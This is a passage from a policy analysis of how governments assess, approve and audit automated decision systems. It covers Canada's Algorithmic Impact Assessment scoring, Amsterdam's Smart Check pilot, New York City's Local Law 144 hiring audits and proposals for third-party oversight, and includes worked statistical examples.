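Canada's detailed version of the written report is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a compulsory questionnaire for federal departments. The resulting score determines what else they must do. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover about 97 institutions. They apply to software that supports an administrative decision, even if an official makes the final choice, and to pilots that affect real people.

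However, the rules exclude the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefit as well as collecting tax. This matters because a tax authority also ran the Dutch childcare benefit. Software that only automates calculations or follows rules set out in legislation is exempt too. A department could try to describe income averaging as just a calculation, but the argument would be weak if the law did not prescribe the averaging.

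Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before a high-risk system's first use. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, lenders that score people's credit, and some insurers. A private employer that uses a system to rank CVs does not have to do one. The deployer describes how it will use the system, who may be affected, the specific risks, the human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong. Article 27 does not require evidence that the human oversight works, which Green considers essential.

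The EU has postponed this duty, among others, to December 2027. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the amendments partly to sustained industry pressure.

New South Wales introduced a self-assessment for its agencies' AI projects in 2022 and added a review committee of specialists from inside and outside government. Agencies send their riskier projects to the committee for advice but remain responsible for the decision to proceed.

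| | Who must do it | Who reads it | Who can refuse before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Most federal departments | The public, and at least one outside expert from level II upwards | The department's top official at level III; the Treasury Board at level IV |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, lenders, some insurers | The market surveillance authority | Only the deployer |
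| New South Wales | State agencies using AI | The review committee, for riskier projects | Only the agency, after advice |
| Green's proposal | Government agencies, for high-stakes uses | The public | An elected body, or the agency after public comment |

In most of these arrangements, the organisation that wants to use a system also decides whether it may. The main exception is Canada's highest level, where the decision goes to the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. A deployer that sends an Article 27 assessment to a market surveillance authority doesn't have to wait for its consent, but the authority can use its ordinary powers to order changes if the system breaks the Act's rules.

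### Scoring a disability benefit system

As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers give a raw impact score of up to 169 points, and the mitigation answers give a separate score of up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: up to 25% is level I, 26–50% is level II, 51–75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

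Suppose a department wants software that recommends whether to award a disability benefit. The maximum scores below are official, and the department's scores are invented.

| Area | Maximum | Department's score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 1 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 | 34 |
| Data | 55 | 31 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **96** |
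| Consultations | 10 | 6 |
| Other mitigation | 67 | 52 |
| **Mitigation score** | **77** | **58** |

The mitigation score is 75% of the maximum, so the department gets no deduction. The system's raw score of 96 is 57% of 169, which puts it at level III.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 version, sets the duties for each level. At level III, the department must:

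- have at least one outside expert review the system, and publish the review or a summary
- analyse how the effects differ by gender and other characteristics
- tell applicants that it uses the software, and publish a description of it
- leave the final decision to a human
- give reasons to anyone it refuses
- train its staff and prepare for the system being unavailable
- obtain approval from the deputy head, the official who runs the department

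Some duties apply at every level, including legal consultation, bias testing, monitoring and providing a way to challenge decisions. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it publishes the final results.

With four more mitigation points, for a total of 62, the department would pass the 80% mark and its score would fall to 81.6, or 48%, which is level II. It would still need the expert review, but would no longer need the deputy head's approval or a human to make the final decision. The deduction lowered the score of one assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada from 54 to 46 points. Rewarding precautions is reasonable, but such a sharp threshold gives a department just below it a strong reason to look for a few more points. Another weakness is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer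 is unknown. On a risk question, a department that has not investigated a danger therefore gets a better score than one that has found it.

One Canadian assessment shows how much depends on the department's own judgement. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model for unemployment benefits. The department has to recalculate about 300,000 claims a year when new information arrives. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close the cases with no predicted change and officers can concentrate on the rest.

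The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire and scored the model at 30 points, which made it level I. The model therefore needed no expert review, notice to claimants or special approval. Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data, such as whether the system connects to other IT systems. The department judged that the model would have little or no effect on claimants' economic interests, which added only one point. It also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable. It pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog into six answers, including its explanation of why the effect on people's rights would be small.

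The department did plan some sensible checks. Officers would review a random sample of the closed cases and recalculate any claim that a client asked about. But the department said the model was 90% accurate in recognising claims that need no change, which is ambiguous. It could mean that the model recognises 90% of the claims that need no change, or that 10% of the claims it closes should have changed. In the second case, closing 100,000 claims would leave 10,000 with the wrong benefit. An outside expert would probably have asked which was meant, but at level I nobody had to consult one.

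Even when the directive requires a review, the department chooses the reviewers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to check the score first and stop if they find discrepancies. It also recommends choosing reviewers from outside the department and includes rules on conflicts of interest. But reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's results, and the department can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons.

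The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official in the department sign a summary of how the system complies and send it to the Secretariat before launch. This would at least put one person's name to the claims and let someone outside the department question them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took more care over its welfare algorithm than most of these rules would have required. In 2021, the city began work on a fairer way to detect welfare fraud. Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) labelled applications for social assistance that seemed to need further investigation, and an employee then checked the label. The city says the model learned from past cases and used 15 pieces of data about each application. It listed its analysis of bias by age, nationality and country of birth as one of the new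 approach's advantages. The city tried the system on real applications from April to July 2023.

Tests before the pilot had revealed bias, and the city revised the model. In the blog post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, Mark, a technology consultant, describes one of the corrections as reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more when the model learns. He reports that the early version unfairly singled out migrants and men, and the later one did the same to Dutch nationals and women. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) confirms that bias against women was among the problems in the live pilot, and reports that these problems led the city to scrap the system.

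A correction based on past cases can fail in this way because new applicants differ from earlier ones, and changing the weights to help one group can make the model worse for another. The employee who checked the labels one at a time could not easily have noticed this.

The city also consulted its Participatieraad, an advisory council that represented welfare recipients. Members opposed the project, and discrimination was one of their main concerns. The council could not stop the pilot, but the live results gave members good reason to feel vindicated. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, citizens played a crucial role in developing the algorithm, and the team struggled to explain the project clearly.

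People close to the project still disagree about what the pilot showed. The city's platform describes the results as positive on the pilot's own measures. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed promising early results had vindicated the approach, according to the Pulitzer Center, while a critic thought the problems could not be fixed. Both views can be partly right, because a model can meet its overall targets and still treat one group worse. Testing could not determine how much unequal treatment to accept, so the city had to decide.

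Elected politicians took part in that decision. The responsible alderman, a member of the city's executive, decided to end the project. Two parties on the city council, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a technical session, which took place in March 2024 and covered the model, the evaluation and bias. On 17 April the council members backed the alderman's decision.

This was close to the public review Green wants, but it came after the pilot had already exposed real applicants to the risk. A small, closely watched pilot may be unavoidable, since the tests on old data did not reveal everything. The city council should have to approve such a pilot in advance, along with a limit on how unequal the results may be before the pilot stops.

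### Cost, delay and the power to refuse

A large agency, such as a national benefits agency, can manage Green's experiments. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of eligible claimants, and a department expects the software to help them reduce this to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the department needs about 1,500 eligible claims decided with the software and 1,500 without. At half an hour per file, that is 1,500 hours, or nearly a year's work for one caseworker. Testing the effect on foreign residents separately would take about 3,000 of their files. A small city may not be able to do this much testing, so cities that buy the same product should share the tests.

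The delay depends mostly on the form of approval. Canada's guide suggests allowing one to three months for expert review, which is short compared with the time it takes to develop a benefits system. Notice-and-comment could take far longer, since the American rulemakings that Engler cites took four years on average. Waiting also hurts claimants, some of whom may be owed more money. A legislature could limit the full procedure to high-stakes systems and set a deadline for the reviewing body. A missed deadline should not count as approval, although in Poland it in effect does for binding opinions.

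Green acknowledges that getting the public to participate well is an open challenge. Vendors can pay people to write comments and attend meetings, while someone who is ill or looking after children may not even hear about the proposal. An advisory council of benefit recipients is a better channel, particularly if the city pays the members and gives them technical help. Such a council also needs legal protection. In December 2023 Amsterdam's executive proposed withdrawing the ordinance that established the Participatieraad, the city's council of welfare recipients, and the city council agreed, as recorded in Amsterdam City Council's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The Participatieraad had lost its legal basis by the time politicians took their final vote on Smart Check.

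Democratic approval can also fail when everyone follows the procedure. A government with a majority can approve its own systems, and voters may support harsh treatment of people they suspect of fraud. The Dutch parliament passed the childcare benefit law without a hardship clause. This reliance on majority approval is the most serious weakness in Green's plan, because a majority is likely to overlook welfare recipients. His limits on unacceptable uses would help only if they were in a law that the approving body could not waive.

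A better arrangement would require two approvals. An independent body, such as an ombudsman's technical inspectors or a central regulator of the kind Tutt proposed, would check the evidence and could refuse a system that did not work as described. Elected representatives would then decide whether the purpose justified the remaining risk. They could reject an accurate system they found unacceptable, but could not approve a faulty one that the independent body had refused, however popular it was. Approval should expire after a few years, so that the department has to present results from actual use to renew it.

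## Finding and auditing systems in use

Approval before use covers only the systems somebody submits. Departments, employers and lenders already run many systems that nobody approved, and an approved system can change after launch. An overseer therefore also has to find the systems in use, rank them by risk, obtain their records, test them, order changes and check again.

### Finding the systems

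Many governments start with a register. The main examples differ in what they cover and in who has to contribute.

| List | What it covers | Entries | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Tools that influence public bodies' decisions or deal directly with the public | 33 in January 2025 | No law enforces publication |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Public bodies' algorithms, including fixed rules | Several hundred in early 2025 | Omitted most of central government's AI systems in 2024 |
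| US federal inventories | Federal agencies' uses of AI | More than 1,700 in December 2024 | Leave out simple rule-based software |
| EU database (planned) | High-risk AI systems under the AI Act | Registration duties start in December 2027 | Private deployers don't have to register |

The three existing lists have probably grown since those dates, but a long list can still be incomplete. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only about 5% of them in the Dutch register. The law requires American agencies to publish inventories, but in 2023 the Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 inventories it checked.

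In Britain, much of the information about these systems has come from outside government. Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* describes the legal charity's own register of more than fifty public-sector systems. Researchers uncovered most known uses through laborious work such as freedom of information requests. Although the register isn't directly comparable with the official one, a small charity should not have been able to find more tools than the government had published.

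The EU database will be more useful for finding vendors than for finding employers. A vendor of CV-ranking software will have to register the product, and a public authority will have to register that it uses the software, but a bank or retailer that uses it to hire staff will not. An inspector who finds a fault in the product would need the vendor's customer list to learn which companies use it.

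*Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, published by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner in January 2026, examined how much the public can find out about automated decisions without a register. The office's staff identified 64 statutes that let 23 federal agencies automate decisions. In October 2025 they searched each agency's website, its AI transparency statement and the information it must publish under freedom of information law. Only four agencies (17%) disclosed that they used automated decisions. Nine more mentioned the subject without confirming any use, and ten did not mention it.

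Where an agency disclosed nothing, the staff looked for outside evidence, such as news articles and independent reviews. They found signs of automation at two agencies and could not tell whether the other 17 used it. No agency had published a policy on when and how it automates decisions.

An agency may have permission to automate and never use it, so the 17 are not necessarily hiding anything. The commissioner's staff did not ask the agencies because they wanted to know what an ordinary person could discover. As a result, nobody outside those agencies can tell an agency that uses no automation from one that uses it without disclosing it. An overseer with legal powers could find out by writing to all 23 agencies, then checking some of the answers on site.

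The OAIC has since updated its publication guidelines to put the review's recommendations into effect. The guidelines ask agencies to list the decisions they automate, using anything from simple calculators to machine learning. According to *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* (Carroll, 2026), the new duty to mention automation in privacy policies also covers decisions that a program substantially shapes but does not make. These policies will not show whether the automation works.

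New York City's reliance on agencies to report their own systems has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools three years after the state comptroller first criticised its approach. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but the count does not show how many tools are missing.

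An overseer can estimate how many systems are still unidentified by comparing two lists, as biologists do to count animals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a register contains 120 systems and a search of purchasing records finds 80, of which 40, or half, are also in the register. If the register also contains half of all systems, there are 240. The two lists together contain 160, so about 80 remain to be found.

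The estimate of 240 assumes that appearing in purchasing records doesn't make a system more or less likely to appear in the register. Software that an agency wrote itself will be missing from purchasing records, and if the agency also failed to register it, the true total is higher than 240. Staff interviews and complaint files are better ways to find such systems.

### Deciding what to audit first

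No overseer can examine everything it finds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it has 40 inspectors who each work 220 days a year, and that a full audit takes 110 inspector-days. Together the inspectors work 8,800 days a year, enough for 80 audits. Auditing 1,200 systems would take 15 years, by which time vendors would have replaced most of them. Auditing the riskiest 240 would take three years.

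Even this is optimistic, because it leaves no time for training, court cases or return visits, and Poland's whole commission plans to have only 70 staff. The ranking therefore matters a great deal. A system should rank high if a mistake would cost someone their income or job, if it affects many people, and if staff rarely correct it. Complaints should raise a system's rank, but a lack of complaints should not lower it, since people often don't know that software was involved.

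Deployers should not rank the risk of their own systems. A Canadian department put its unemployment benefits model in the lowest risk category after judging that the model would barely affect claimants' finances. In New York City, according to Route Fifty, agencies have had their tools' risks assessed on a "consultative or voluntary basis", so the riskiest tools may not be assessed at all.

Inspectors could instead spend two days on a desk check of each of the 1,200 systems. That would take 2,400 inspector-days and delay the three-year programme by about three months, which is reasonable for a ranking that doesn't depend on the deployers. The overseer should also reserve a few audits each year for systems drawn at random from the other 960. If several of those have serious faults, the ranking is wrong.

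Auditing each shared product only once would save more time. Suppose the 240 riskiest systems are 80 products with three deployers each, and half of every audit concerns the product. Inspectors would spend 55 days on each product and another 55 on each deployer. That totals 17,600 inspector-days, so they would finish in two years instead of three.

### Obtaining the records

The first demand should be to keep everything, including old versions of the model. Even published audits can disappear. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of New York's hiring audits, found employers erasing old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

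The auditor then needs a record of each decision, including those on rejected applicants, with the date, software version, score, cut-off, final outcome and any change staff made. The vendor contract and earlier test results are also useful because they show what the deployer knew. Alex Engler's CASC proposal would let American agencies obtain such material by subpoena.

Before analysing the records, the auditor should check that they are complete. If an employer hands over 500 applications but the vendor billed it for screening 620, someone has to explain the other 120. The auditor can also check whether people who complained appear in the records.

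Data on sex and ethnicity are often missing because many applicants decline to provide them and some employers never ask. An auditor can survey a sample of applicants confidentially or, where the law allows, ask a statistical office to match the records. Both take time, so an overseer should tell deployers in advance which data to collect and require them to keep the answers away from recruiters.

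### What each kind of access establishes

| Access to | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether groups get different results, and which changes to a file alter its score | Why the system behaves this way |
| Data | Whether past cases measure the right thing, and whom they leave out | How much weight the system gives each item |
| Code and model | Which rules, weights and cut-offs apply, and whether the tested version is the one in use | Whether the data are correct, and what staff do with the result |
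| Staff and their files | How people use the results, and who knew about faults | Patterns across thousands of cases |

A hiring tool might lower the score of anyone with a gap in their employment history. An auditor could see from the outputs that it shortlists fewer women. The auditor could also test the tool, without seeing its code, by submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year gap. If the CV with the gap consistently scores lower, the gap is the cause.

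The training data might then explain where the penalty came from. If the employer's recruiters used to reject people with gaps, few of its past hires will have one, and a model trained to find similar applicants will also penalize gaps. With access to the model, an auditor could measure the penalty and check whether the vendor has changed it since the complaint without disclosing it. Code without the trained model would be much less useful, because training code doesn't contain what the model learned.

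Only the recruiters can explain what a low score leads to. It may do little harm if they read every CV, but it amounts to a rejection if they stop after the top 50. The auditor should interview them and compare their answers with the logs, since people tend to overestimate how carefully they check.

### A worked hiring audit

Suppose a screening tool advances 60 of 200 women (30%) and 120 of 300 men (40%). The impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, or 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. This is below the American four-fifths benchmark of 0.8.

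The next step is to ask how easily chance could have produced the gap. Overall, the tool advanced 180 of the 500 applicants, or 36%. If it treated men and women alike, the gap between their rates would still vary from one group of applicants to the next. Its standard error, which measures that variation, is

√(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/200 + 1/300)) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points.

The actual gap is 10 points, which is about 2.3 standard errors (z ≈ 2.3). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in 44. Statisticians usually call a result significant if chance would produce it less than one time in 20, which corresponds to a z of about 2. This tool therefore narrowly fails both tests. If it had advanced four more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and z about 1.8.

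The two tests measure different things and can disagree. If a tool advances 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the ratio is also 0.75, but z is only about 0.5, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If it advances 38% of 20,000 women and 40% of 20,000 men, the ratio is an acceptable 0.95, but z is about 4.1. That gap is almost certainly real, though it may be too small to matter. An auditor should report both figures and the number of applicants.

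Neither figure proves that the tool discriminates. Suppose the 500 people applied for two different jobs:

| | Women advanced | Men advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 30 of 50 (60%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Office job | 30 of 150 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |

Within each job, the tool advances men and women at the same rate. The overall gap exists because most of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. Combining jobs can also hide a real disparity in one of them, so an auditor should always ask for the figures by job.

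Even within one job, a gap in selection rates between groups may have a legitimate explanation. Under American employment law, an employer can defend a practice that excludes more women than men by showing that the job requires it, and the applicant can respond that a less harmful alternative would have worked. Similar selection rates also don't show that a tool assesses people well, since random scoring could produce them.

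The benchmark is now politically contested. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are based on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable for practices that exclude one group more than others, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines. Auditors could still calculate the ratio if the guidelines were rescinded.

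### Ordering changes and checking again

An order should state the fault, the deadline for correcting it and the test the corrected system must pass. With an order such as "Stop lowering scores for employment gaps by 1 March, and send us the new version for testing", the vendor knows what to do and the inspector knows what to look for, whereas "Reduce bias" is too vague to enforce.

The inspector can start by running the old applications through the new version to see whose results changed, including anyone who now does worse. In Amsterdam, a correction to the welfare model helped migrants and men but was followed by bias against Dutch nationals and women. Old applications cannot reveal everything, so the inspector also needs results for new applicants.

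A check on a few new applicants is very unreliable. Suppose the vendor changed nothing and the tool still advances 30% of women and 40% of men in the long run. In a sample of 100 women and 100 men, it would meet the four-fifths benchmark by chance more than a third of the time. With 3,000 of each, it would do so less than 4% of the time. A small employer may take years to receive that many applications, which is another reason to pool figures from everyone who uses the product.

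The overseer also has to know when the software changes. Gerchick and colleagues compared audits of the same tools from 2023 and 2024 but often could not interpret differences in the results because the audits gave no version number. Vendors should have to number their versions and report major changes, so that a clean result for one version doesn't exempt the next from scrutiny.

### New York City's Local Law 144

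New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the requirement, Local Law 144, on 5 July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

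The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using it, though other discrimination laws still apply. The main idea is that publicity will push employers towards fairer tools and let applicants avoid the worst ones.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined whether applicants could find this information. Five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

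The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and notices can go to candidates by email or post. More importantly, the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore buy identical software when only one of them has to audit it. Each employer decides whether the rules cover its use of the tool, and outsiders cannot check that decision. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit does not show whether an employer broke the law.

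Employers also have a financial reason not to publish bad audit results. One violation at the maximum rate costs $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with bad figures might help someone bring one. The early results look consistent with employers withholding such audits, since 96% of the impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8, but the tools may also have been mostly fair.

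Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits from 44 reports and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference between this result and the earlier, far more favorable figure comes from counting audits instead of ratios. Each audit contains many ratios, so it can have one low ratio among dozens of high ones.

The larger problem is that readers can learn little from the ratios, because 83% of the audits left out some applicants whose race or sex the auditor did not know. Suppose a tool advances 90 of 250 women (36%) and 120 of 300 men (40%), a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 90 of 300 (30%) and the ratio 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in this kind of worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They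 accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

The law also requires the wrong measure for tools that give scores. Auditors count how many people in each group score above the median, but an employer may interview only the very top scorers. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The official ratio is 1, which means the groups are treated as equal. But if the top 50 consists of 10 women and 40 men, and the recruiter reads only those CVs, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.25.

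Some audits did not use data from the employer's own applicants. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, and to use test data when there are too few real cases. Readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports, and at least one auditor generated the scores at random, which reveals nothing about the tool.

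Much of this follows from gaps in the rules. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors paid by employers have a reason not to be too demanding. A better law would require audits to report results at the cut-off the employer uses, for its own applicants and for each type of job. It would also require employers to file every audit with the regulator, which would publish them all in one place, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

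Connecticut's law on automated hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices to applicants but no bias audits, according to Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A court hearing a discrimination claim may consider an employer's own testing. Notices cost less than audits, and New York's audits were poor enough to make Connecticut's choice understandable. But applicants who know which tool was used still cannot calculate how it treats everyone else.

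### Checking the overseer's own work

An audit showed that Local Law 144 also had a weak enforcer. The New York State Comptroller, who is independent of the city government, examined the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

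The comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline as if to report a hiring tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore not evidence that employers were complying.

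The DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. When the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. Some may not be confirmed, but if even half are, the department missed most of what it should have found. It had not used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. It also reviewed only companies that had published an audit, so it could not catch any that had ignored the law.

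Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an account by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells the bias audits the law requires. The DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The point about resources is fair, but the lack of evidence is a weak defense because the department rarely looked for violations.

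The DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody reports. Those were arguably the most important, since most rejected applicants cannot tell that an audit is missing.

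The department has more capacity now. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making as an area of scrutiny and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. A council bill from May 2026 would add an AI oversight office inside the department, with its own complaints portal. These changes could correct the weak reviews, but only a change to the rules can stop employers from deciding for themselves that the law doesn't apply to them.

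Other overseers could copy the comptroller's methods at little cost. Every year, an outside auditor could submit a few test complaints and re-examine a random sample of the systems that inspectors had cleared. It could also give inspectors a tool with a known fault and see whether they find the fault. If they find it in 12 of 20 trials, they are missing about 40% of faults of that kind, and a clean report from them deserves less trust. Counting completed audits would not reveal these misses and would reward inspectors for hurrying.

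Outside auditors also have to check whether their recommendations were carried out. In 2026 the comptroller followed up on a separate 2023 audit of how city agencies govern AI and found that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations. City law also required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026, to assess agencies' tools and set up a process for public complaints. Route Fifty reports that in August City Hall told reporters the office was moving ahead and had six posts in the budget, but City Hall had announced nothing further about the office's work. The comptroller cannot compel the city to act, so the city council, which controls the budget and set the deadline, has to ask why the office missed it.

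## Giving industry and civil society defined roles

The students who searched employers' websites for New York's hiring audits had no official role, so they could not make an employer explain why an audit was missing. Most outsiders who investigate automated decisions are in the same position, while vendors and deployers hold nearly all the evidence. A law can specify what companies must hand over, who checks it, and what outsiders may do with it.

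### Tripartism

Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed an ambitious role for outsiders in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. An inspector who deals with the same company for years can build trust with it, so that the company admits faults early and the inspector gives it time to correct them instead of fining it. But familiarity makes it easier for the inspector to overlook violations as a favour. Governments can rotate inspectors or limit their discretion, but Ayres and Braithwaite argue in *Tripartism*, an article on the same idea, that these remedies also discourage cooperation.

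Their solution keeps the inspector's discretion and adds a third party, a public-interest group such as a union or consumer organisation, with three rights:

- It sees the information the regulator has.
- It has a seat when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It can enforce the law in court, as the regulator can.

Suppose a labour inspectorate finds that a CV-ranking tool lowers the scores of people with employment gaps. The vendor offers to remove the penalty within a year if the inspectorate does not fine it. An overworked inspectorate might accept. A women's organisation with all three rights could read the test results, argue for a deadline of one month, and sue if the other two settled on bad terms. It would rarely need to sue, because the vendor and the inspectorate would know that it could. It would need the test results to judge whether the vendor really needed a year, and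 it would need standing in court because protest alone could not stop the deal.

The group might also decide that the vendor's offer was reasonable. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some forms of capture are desirable, roughly because leniency can sometimes benefit the public too.

Companies can also capture the group. A vendor might fund it or offer its director a job. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the group's position contestable, so that a rival can expose a weak group and replace it. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their work, argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their reforms are therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare.

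The critique is serious for automated decisions because contestability requires competing groups. Few groups in any country can interpret a model's test results, and rejected applicants seldom have their own organisation because they rarely know one another. Public grants could support a second competent group, and both groups should have to disclose any money they receive from vendors. These measures would not remove the risk, but the same risk exists when the regulator and the vendor settle matters alone, and fewer outsiders are then able to notice a problem.

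Campaign groups can judge most settlements from test results, complaint figures and the draft order, and named representatives could read anything more sensitive under a duty of confidentiality. Vendors will object to showing campaigners their trade secrets, which is reasonable for source code.

### Duties for vendors and deployers

These rights are of little use if the company has kept no records. According to *Regulatory Theory*, a collection of essays on regulation, Braithwaite's 1982 article on "enforced self-regulation" recognised that companies contribute a great deal to successful regulation, but it left the state to set norms, monitor and enforce. The EU's AI Act divides the work similarly, with vendors generally assessing their own systems and the authority checking afterwards.

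From December 2027, the vendor of a high-risk system must document its design, training data, tests and known limits, and keep this file for ten years. Deployers must keep the system's logs, but only for six months unless another law requires longer. Six months is too short, because a rejected applicant may take that long to discover that software was involved, and the Uber case took six years. Deployers should keep the logs behind refusals for at least as long as the period for bringing a discrimination claim, in storage that recruiters cannot open.

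Vendors and deployers should both have to test the model, because they know different things. The vendor can compare versions and test each one before release. Only the deployer knows its applicants and its cut-off, so it should check the results at that cut-off and send them to the vendor.

**Incident reports.** The AI Act requires vendors to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Such incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Deployers that identify a serious incident must tell both the vendor and the authority. This duty works better for sudden failures than for discrimination, which a company may never have measured.

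*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recommends a national system in which outsiders can also report incidents. It cites research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But it also notes that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to city hotlines about problems such as the state of their streets. An incident system should therefore regularly survey people who received a refusal, as well as take reports.

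Public buyers can use contracts to secure rights that the law does not give them. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes voluntary model clauses for AI purchases, based on earlier ones from Amsterdam. A good contract for a benefits system would let the department and any public auditor run their own tests, read the logs and publish the findings. It would also let the department suspend the system without penalty. The vendor would have to give notice before each new version and help explain individual refusals, so that claimants are not denied an explanation on grounds of trade secrecy.

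A national benefits agency can insist on such terms, but a small retailer buying a standard hiring tool usually has to accept the vendor's contract. Legislation should therefore give private deployers a minimum right to test what they buy.

### Choosing the auditor

Raji and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer examines its supplier. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body, such as a regulator or an outside firm, examines the product. First-party audits are cheap and can find faults before sale, and the company's staff have the best access. But those staff work for the organisation that would lose money if they found something serious. Google, for instance, dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, a technology that later became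 central to its products.

An outside audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a self-assessment if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and can ignore the result, Raji and colleagues warn. Audits of two hiring-software vendors illustrate this. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed the documentation of only one assessment and did not independently evaluate the data or models. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the results. Pymetrics took part in a "cooperative audit", in which it helped to frame the auditors' questions.

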